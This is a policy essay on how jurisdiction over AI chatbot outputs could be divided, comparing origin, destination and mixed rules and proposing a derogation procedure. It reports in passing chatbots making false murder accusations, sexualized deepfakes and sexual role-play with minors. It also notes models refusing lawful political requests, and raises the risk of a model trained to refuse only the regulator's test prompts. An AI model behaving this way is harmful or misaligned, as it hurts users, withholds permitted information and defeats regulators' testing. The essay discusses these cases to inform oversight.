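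EU law lets people ask a search engine to remove certain results about them. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, ordered Google to remove such results worldwide. Google removed them only from its European sites, and later offered to hide them from anyone searching in the home country of the person who requested the removal. The CNIL found this inadequate and fined Google 100,000 euros. In *Google v CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law does not require worldwide removal, partly because many countries outside the Union do not recognize such a right or balance it differently against access to information. Google must still remove the results throughout the EU and at least seriously discourage users there from finding them on its other sites.

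The Court left national authorities free to weigh privacy against freedom of information and, where appropriate, to order removal from every version worldwide. France's highest administrative court annulled the fine in 2020.

Nine days after the Google judgment, the Court of Justice decided *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook Ireland* (2019). Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a post that called her a traitor and a corrupt oaf. The Court held that the e-Commerce Directive does not stop a national court from ordering a host to remove such a post worldwide, as long as the order respects international law. The order may also cover posts that convey essentially the same message, but only if the host can find them without making its own legal assessment.

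That limit would be hard to apply to a chatbot. Facebook can search for copies of a sentence, but a model can express the same insult in thousands of ways. To prevent all of them, the provider would have to judge each answer, which the Court did not want to require of hosts. The ruling also concerned companies that store other people's posts, so it does not determine what a court may order from a company whose model wrote the words.

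Australia's eSafety Commissioner challenged geoblocking most directly. In April 2024 a teenager stabbed a bishop during a livestreamed church service in Sydney, and the commissioner ordered X to remove 65 posts showing the attack. X hid them from users in Australia. The commissioner considered this inadequate because Australians could still see the posts through a VPN. The commissioner then obtained a temporary court order requiring X to hide them from everyone.

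In May a federal judge, Geoffrey Kennett, refused to extend that order. Australian law required X to take "all reasonable steps" to remove the posts, and he did not think this included deciding what people in other countries could see. Most of the people affected would have had no connection with Australia, and courts abroad would probably have ignored the order. The commissioner dropped the case in June, so the court never issued a final judgment.

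These cases don't prohibit worldwide orders, but they show that judges usually need a particular reason to issue one. With AI models, the strongest reason would probably be a false accusation against a real person. If a chatbot falsely tells users that a man in Linz murdered his children, correcting it everywhere deprives nobody of lawful information. A worldwide order against insulting a king would be much harder to defend, because it would impose one country's view of monarchy on people who don't share it.

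### Complying, exporting or leaving

A company that follows each country's law may help governments censor. Technology makes this easier, because once a company can identify Emirati users and restrict their answers, it is less able to tell the next government that its request is impossible. Notifying users of the restriction does not give them the missing answer. Some laws violate human rights, and some, such as Hungary's limits on content about homosexuality, violate a higher law that binds the state. A company that obeys such a law until a court strikes it down may withhold lawful information for years.

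If the company instead applies one country's restriction everywhere, it doesn't have to locate users, but it applies that country's law to users elsewhere. Some Chinese models, for example, refuse political requests from Europeans, although no Chinese rule requires them to refuse foreigners. The same objection applies to a democracy's law. Germans may have good historical reasons to restrict Nazi symbols, but those reasons don't automatically apply to a museum in Chicago.

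The remaining choice is to refuse the government's demand and accept the consequences. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court blocked X nationwide because the company had refused to suspend certain accounts and had no legal representative in the country. X gave in, paid its fines and returned in October. Google held out longer in China, where it stopped censoring its search engine in 2010 and redirected users to its Hong Kong site. It has had almost no share of the mainland search market since.

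Refusal can also hurt users, because they can lose the whole service, as Italians briefly lost ChatGPT in 2023. People in a country with severe censorship may be better off with a chatbot that answers 99% of their questions and openly declines the rest, especially if the alternative is a state-approved model that doesn't disclose what it withholds. This argument is weaker when the missing 1% is what they most need to know, such as how to find a doctor who will treat them without reporting them to the police. OpenAI's promise of easy access to "safety-critical information" could cover this, but the policy does not specify whether the promise still applies if the law forbids the answer.

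### The transatlantic dispute

The US government has objected to European digital rules on speech and trade grounds. In February 2025 President Trump directed officials to examine whether British or EU policies pushed American companies to undermine free speech, and threatened tariffs in response to foreign digital taxes and regulations. After the EU fined X in December 2025, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people. Later that month the State Department imposed visa bans on Thierry Breton, the former European commissioner who championed the Digital Services Act, and four people from organizations that campaign against online hate and disinformation.

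Britain became part of the same dispute because of Grok. Musk accused the British government of looking for "any excuse for censorship". According to Taylor Wessing, a State Department official said on January 13 that "nothing is off the table" and that America would wait to see what Ofcom did. Vergnolle wrote in December 2026 that European regulators were still under intense American pressure to scale back enforcement of the Digital Services Act.

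The Europeans reply that they have a sovereign right to regulate business on their own territory, and that their rules apply to companies of every nationality. The Commission has also brought cases under the Act against AliExpress, Temu and TikTok, which began as Chinese companies. Equal treatment is a good answer to the charge of singling out Americans, but it doesn't answer the charge that the rules restrict speech too much.

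American officials make two different complaints, and geofencing resolves only one of them. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee argued in a July 2025 report that the Digital Services Act leads companies to censor Americans, because platforms tend to use one set of content rules for the whole world. Restricting an answer only in Europe resolves that complaint, since Americans can still get the answer. The other complaint is that an American company should not have to restrict Europeans' speech at all, and geofencing is itself such a restriction.

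The first complaint may encourage country-by-country behavior. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy a foreign government could violate US consumer protection law. He noted that companies might be tempted to simplify compliance by using the same policy everywhere. A company that takes this warning seriously has a legal reason to apply European restrictions only in Europe, even if a single worldwide policy would be cheaper.

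Sexualized deepfakes are a poor example of this dispute because the two sides largely agree about them. In 2025, the US made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and American state officials also criticized Grok. The EU's new ban on AI systems that make such images, in force since December 2, applies to the European market and does not require X to change Grok for Americans.

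The pending European case against X is harder to confine to one territory. X could stop Grok from making certain pictures only for users in Europe, but the Commission is also examining whether X assessed the risks before adding Grok to its network. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its model before launch has little reason to fix it only for Europeans.

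## Would origin, destination or mixed rules suit AI models best?

Italy acted alone against ChatGPT, Spain would have to ask Ireland before restricting an Irish chatbot, and the European Commission supervises the largest services itself. Each arrangement has defenders, but most of them were arguing about television, data protection or American state law.

### One rulebook

Under an origin rule, a company learns one country's law and can then serve all the others. This helps small companies most, because a legal review costs about as much for a firm with a thousand users as for one with a hundred million. Suppose a review costs 10,000 euros per country. A two-person company with a companion app would pay 270,000 euros to launch throughout the EU under a destination rule, but 10,000 under an origin rule. The difference would be negligible for OpenAI. Lancieri and colleagues add that when several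 countries apply their laws to the same product, the obligations often conflict, and a company cannot escape them by moving.

An origin rule also protects users in one destination country from bans imposed by another. A chatbot company in Dublin can ignore a general Hungarian ban on a subject, so it doesn't have to work out which users are in Hungary or risk withholding answers from Austrians by mistake.

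ALIA, Luxembourg's media regulator, has defended the country-of-origin rule because it gives broadcasters a predictable framework. Google, Meta and TikTok relied on it to resist Austria's platform law. The rule protects users from censorship only if the company's home state doesn't censor.

### Rules made by the people affected

The democratic case for a destination rule is that users can vote on the government that makes the rules for them. A Spanish parent who thinks 16 is too young for sexual role-play with a chatbot can vote against a Spanish government that chose that age, but can't vote in Ireland if the provider is based there and Irish rules apply. Mankowski likewise argues that foreigners have no lobby in the home state's legislature.

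American state legislators make a similar argument against federal control. Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports that 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent wrote to Congress on June 16 asking it to drop a plan to override state AI laws. They warned that the freeze would limit what legislators could do while AI was advancing quickly.

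A destination rule also gives companies less reason to relocate. Lancieri and colleagues describe how a company that moves to a lenient country can share its gains with that country through jobs and exports, which encourages the government to stay lenient while people elsewhere bear the harms. Their example is Ireland, whose success they say prompted Luxembourg and the Netherlands to match its incentives. If Spanish law applied to every chatbot used in Spain, a company could still move to Dublin for the taxes, but moving wouldn't exempt it from Spain's age limit.

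Small countries would gain less from this power than large ones. A company that dislikes a rule in Germany will probably comply because it wants the German market. If Malta, which has about half a million people, adopts the same rule, the company may leave instead.

### Two ways to mix them

One option is to copy the television system, which has common minimum rules, supervision by the home state and derogations. Many European media regulators would also apply the receiving country's law to a few subjects, such as the protection of minors. A chatbot company would then follow local rules on those subjects and its home state's rules on everything else.

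The other design is a central supervisor. Kranenborg wants one for the largest data protection cases, and the EU has chosen one for general-purpose AI models. In the United States, LawAI, a legal research institute, favors stronger federal authority over the most advanced models and narrower limits on state law than Congress has been considering. A central supervisor makes the choice of home state nearly irrelevant. But if it is weak or slow, people in every state lose protection, whereas under a destination rule the other states can still act when one fails to.

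### What made the origin rule workable

Receiving states accepted the origin rule for television because they got something in return. They shared minimum rules with the home state, could identify that state and had some reason to trust its regulator. If it failed them, they had an exception they could use and a court that bound both sides. AI meets these conditions only partly within the EU, and hardly at all outside it:

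| Condition | Within the EU | EU and United States | EU and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared minimum rules | Some, but few on what a chatbot may say | Very few, apart from those on intimate deepfakes | Opposed rules on political speech |
| Identifiable home state | Yes, for most hosted chatbots | Yes, for most hosted chatbots | Yes, for most hosted chatbots |
| Trust between regulators | Strained, but they still cooperate | Weak | Almost none |
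| Usable exception | Yes, but slow and untested on chatbots | None agreed | None agreed |
| Common court | Yes | No | No |

Within the EU, shared rules are the weakest point because the e-Commerce Directive set few of them for content. The new ban on AI-made intimate images fills part of that gap, but the EU has no common minimum age for sexual role-play with a chatbot.

Trust has also suffered, for example when Sweden's authorities could not act on Lithuania's complaints about a Russian channel. The common court is still the best reason to keep the origin rule, because it can overrule either government, but it is slow. It ruled against Hungary's 2021 law on content about homosexuality almost five years after Hungary passed it.

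Under an origin rule, the home state supervises its companies' services on behalf of users abroad, but this supervision is missing between the EU and the United States. Spain could reasonably leave American chatbots to an American authority only if that authority also protected people in Spain. California's companion chatbot law covers only users in California, and China's measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in mainland China. Neither protects a teenager in Madrid, so if Spain deferred to the home state, nobody would regulate what the chatbot told that teenager.

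The US Constitution might also prevent an American regulator from helping. Musk's company xAI is suing Colorado over a law against algorithmic discrimination. According to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by compelling speech and discriminating by content and viewpoint. If courts accept such arguments, an American regulator would find it very hard to enforce a European standard on hate speech.

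Spain and China disagree about the purpose of the rules. An origin rule would require Spain to allow a chatbot that followed Chinese limits on political speech, and Spanish users would have no court to appeal to. Spain can already allow such a chatbot, but it has no reason to promise China that it always will.

Lancieri and colleagues expect AI rules to fragment rather than converge on a worldwide agreement or on European or American rules. They also expect occasional cooperation, possibly among clubs of countries with similar interests. An origin rule could work in such a club. The e-Commerce Directive already extends to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein, which share much of the EU's law. The Council of Europe's television convention is a less encouraging example, because RT DE used a Serbian license under it to try to reach Germany.

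### The American dispute over state laws

American states meet more of these conditions than the EU and the United States do. Their companies are easy to locate, and federal courts can settle disputes between a state and a company from another state. The states still use destination rules. A chatbot company in Texas has to follow California's companion law for Californian users, and may have to check the laws of the fourteen other states on Jones and Wirz's list.

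The White House and some members of Congress want federal law to preempt, or override, these state laws. This would either replace the state rules with a federal one or leave a gap. It would not create an origin rule, because Texas law would not apply to the company in California.

In 2025, House Republicans proposed to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years, but the Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1, according to Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*. LawAI says this moratorium would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Unlike European governments in the television bargain, the states would have received no common minimum rules in exchange.

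In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot itself cancel a state law, and ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reports that states were regulating AI more six months later. In April 2026 the department joined xAI's case against Colorado over the state's AI law. The department argues that the law violates the Constitution's equal protection guarantee, while xAI also claims that Colorado is unlawfully regulating companies outside the state. This second claim is an objection to destination rules in general, and it could threaten chatbot laws too if it succeeded.

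Colorado agreed not to enforce its AI bias law until the court ruled on xAI's request to block it (Bloomberg Government, *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, 2026). In May the state replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027, but the case continues.

The federal bills of 2026 offer the states more:

- The GUARD Act would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to disclose that they are not human. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on April 30, according to Senator Hawley's office. States could apply their own laws if these were "at least as protective", IAPP's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* reports. This is close to minimum harmonization, but without an origin rule, so a company would still have to follow every stricter state's law.
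- A rival bill from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz would override conflicting state laws but let states protect children under 13, according to The Daily Signal. It would require family accounts through which parents could read their children's chats.
- A draft by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would have preempted state laws on how companies develop models for three years, while leaving states free to regulate how people use them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported it in June. After seven weeks of comments, the sponsors turned part of it into the FRONTIER Act, which overrides fewer state laws and requires independent audits of the largest developers, according to Capitol Releases.

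In a statement from Rep. Obernolte's office, supporters of the FRONTIER Act argue, like defenders of an origin rule, that uniform standards are better than fifty different ones. They also say the bill spares smaller developers by covering only companies that spend heavily on AI research. *White House offers to trade state AI preemption* (Stan, 2026) describes a White House offer to support federal laws on children's online safety, digital replicas of real people and age verification if Congress blocks state AI laws.

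US states can also act without a chatbot law. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own states' courts, arguing that it had deceptively marketed ChatGPT as safe (Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*). In the EU, after the 2026 ruling on French age checks, a member state could not simply apply a general law against deceptive marketing to a chatbot company based in another member state.

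Congress had passed no preemption law by late October. According to AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026), Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027 and plan bills on independent testing and company liability, but these are unlikely to become law while Trump can veto them. For now, a chatbot company in the United States faces a destination rule in each state that has a law.

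### The three requests compared

Suppose the chatbot company is in Dublin. In Request A, a teenager in Spain asks for sexual role-play. In Request B, an adult asks about same-sex relationships in a country that restricts the subject. In Request C, someone in Madrid asks about unemployment benefits without naming a country.

| Request and rule | Who decides | How fast | Who bears the error |
|---|---|---|---|
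| A, origin | Ireland | Whenever Ireland chooses to act | Spanish teenagers, if Irish rules are too weak |
| A, destination | Spain | Days or weeks | Adults in Spain who face needless checks |
| A, minimum with derogation | Ireland, then Spain if Ireland does too little | Weeks or months | Teenagers during the delay |
| A, central supervisor | The Commission | Often months or longer | Teenagers or adults across the EU |
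| B, origin | Ireland | Immediately, since the company can answer | Users everywhere, if the home state restricts the subject |
| B, destination | The restricting government | As soon as its law applies | Users there, and people abroad whom the company places there by mistake |
| B, minimum with derogation | Ireland, unless the restricting government obtains an exception | Months for an order, years for a court ruling | Users there until a court strikes the order down |
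| B, central supervisor | The Commission | Often months or longer | Users across the EU, if the supervisor gives in to pressure |
| C, all four | The company and the user | Immediately | The user, who may miss a deadline |

The speeds are rough estimates from earlier cases. Italy's order against ChatGPT took ten days, Latvia suspended a Russian channel about seven months after issuing a warning, and the Commission's Grok case against X has gone more than ten months without a decision.

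For Request A, failing to identify a child does far more harm than checking an adult needlessly. This difference favors giving the receiving state the power to act quickly.

For Request B, by contrast, the greater risk is silence, which may deprive an adult of information about health or safety. A slow procedure helps here because it delays the restriction and gives a court time to stop it.

The choice of rule hardly matters for Request C, because no government wants to suppress the answer. Regulators in any country could require a chatbot to ask where the user is or state which country it has assumed, and consumer law could determine who pays for a harmful mistake.

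### Different rules for different norms

These results are evidence against using one rule for everything a model does. Where governments share an aim but disagree about a threshold, as with age limits, a common minimum should apply everywhere, and the destination country should be able to set a stricter limit for its own users.

Where countries disagree about whether people may have the information, the origin rule is safer, as long as a common court also protects users against the home state. Without such a court, no way of dividing authority between countries works well. A company that decides to comply with a country's restriction can at least limit it to that country and tell users about it.

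Some rules concern the model itself rather than its individual answers. A company cannot test a model for dangerous capabilities, or train it carefully, for one country alone, so these duties suit a central supervisor. The Trahan and Obernolte draft made a similar distinction by separating the development of models from their use, as did the EU by reserving supervision of general-purpose models for the Commission.

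A rule requiring companies to disclose that a chatbot is artificial would work under almost any combination of origin and destination rules. The notice costs little and rarely conflicts with another country's law, so a company can follow the strictest version everywhere.

The division fails when a request belongs to two categories. If a 15-year-old asks whether it is normal to be gay, one government may think the child needs accurate information, while another thinks it must protect children from such content. Hungary defended its restrictions as child protection. Whoever classifies the request largely decides the outcome, so the destination country's government should not make the final classification.

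More categories also mean more disputes and higher costs. It is already unclear whether ChatGPT's designation as a search engine covers ordinary conversations. A small company would have to pay for advice on which rule applied, losing some of the money the origin rule saved it. The list of subjects governed by the receiving state's law should therefore be short.

### A derogation procedure for model behavior

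No government has adopted a derogation procedure designed for AI model outputs. The one below is built from European procedures. Its grounds come from television and e-commerce law, and it includes a request to the home state like the one France had to make to the Czech Republic. The time limits are suggestions. The procedure assumes that the countries share a court and a reviewing body, which could be the Commission.

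1. **Grounds.** The receiving state may act to protect minors, to stop incitement to violence or hatred, or to prevent a serious risk to public health or public security. It may not act because an answer insults an official or contradicts the government.
2. **Evidence.** The regulator tests the service from accounts in its own country, repeats each prompt many times and records the date, the version and the share of prohibited answers.
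3. **Request to the home state.** The regulator sends its results to the home state and the company. The home state has 14 days to act or explain why it won't, and silence counts as a refusal.
4. **Order.** If the response is inadequate, the receiving state may order the company to stop the behavior for users in its territory. The order specifies the result, and the company chooses the method. In an emergency the state can issue the order and make the request on the same day.
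5. **Notice to users.** Anyone whose request the company refuses because of the order learns which country issued it and where to challenge it.
6. **Review.** The reviewing body decides within 30 days of the order. If it misses the deadline, the order lapses. The company and affected users can also go to court.
7. **Expiry.** The order ends after six months unless the regulator repeats its tests on the current version and still finds the problem. The company can ask for an earlier retest.

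The 30-day limit should prevent approvals from arriving just as an order ends, as happened with RTR Planeta, and the 14-day limit fills a gap in the e-Commerce Directive.

The regulator needs many tests because a model's answers vary. Suppose a chatbot writes sexual role-play for a supposed 13-year-old in 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, there is about a 37% chance (0.99^100) that 100 tests would all miss the problem, and about a 5% chance that 300 would. Passing 300 tests still wouldn't prove the chatbot safe. A failure rate of 0.5% would go unnoticed about 22% of the time and would produce about 500 prohibited answers in 100,000 such requests.

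### Objections to the procedure

Governments could use temporary orders for censorship. A state that wanted to hide information about same-sex relationships would describe its order as protecting minors and might keep it in force until the reviewing body decided. A 30-day limit reduces the harm but does not remove it. Requiring the receiving state to get approval first, as television's anti-circumvention procedure does, would delay censors, but it would also delay regulators trying to protect children from a dangerous chatbot.

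The rule that an order lapses if the reviewing body makes no decision by the deadline creates the opposite risk. A body that did not want to confront a powerful company or its government could let the deadline pass without having to defend that choice. It should at least have to publish its reasons whenever an order lapses.

Small companies might block a whole country, or everyone who looks young, instead of fixing the model's behavior. EFF, an American digital rights organization, similarly warns that the GUARD Act's fines of up to $250,000 per violation could lead small developers to exclude young users or disable conversational features. Orders that require a specific fix, with fines only for ignoring them, would reduce that pressure, but they would do nothing about a model that someone runs on a laptop.

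Speed is the hardest problem. Outside emergencies, the request and the review can together take 44 days, but a company can change a system prompt in minutes and release a new model before the review ends. The evidence may then describe a chatbot that no longer exists. The order therefore has to cover the behavior, whichever version produces it. But a company that fixed the problem on the second day would remain under the order until someone retested its product.

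A company could also train its model to refuse the regulator's prompts and little else. The regulator can't keep those prompts secret, because the company has a right to see the evidence against it, but the regulator can use new prompts of the same kind for each retest. If the behavior returned within a year after an order expired, the regulator could issue a new order without another 14-day wait, much as the television directive counts violations over the previous 12 months.

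None of this would catch a harmful update that lasted a week. Only the company can test a new version before anyone uses it. A duty to assess risks before major changes, like the one OpenAI has for ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act, could extend to companion apps. The duty could be limited to a standard set of tests so that small developers could afford it. It would protect children sooner than an order that a regulator can seek only after the chatbot has started to behave harmfully.
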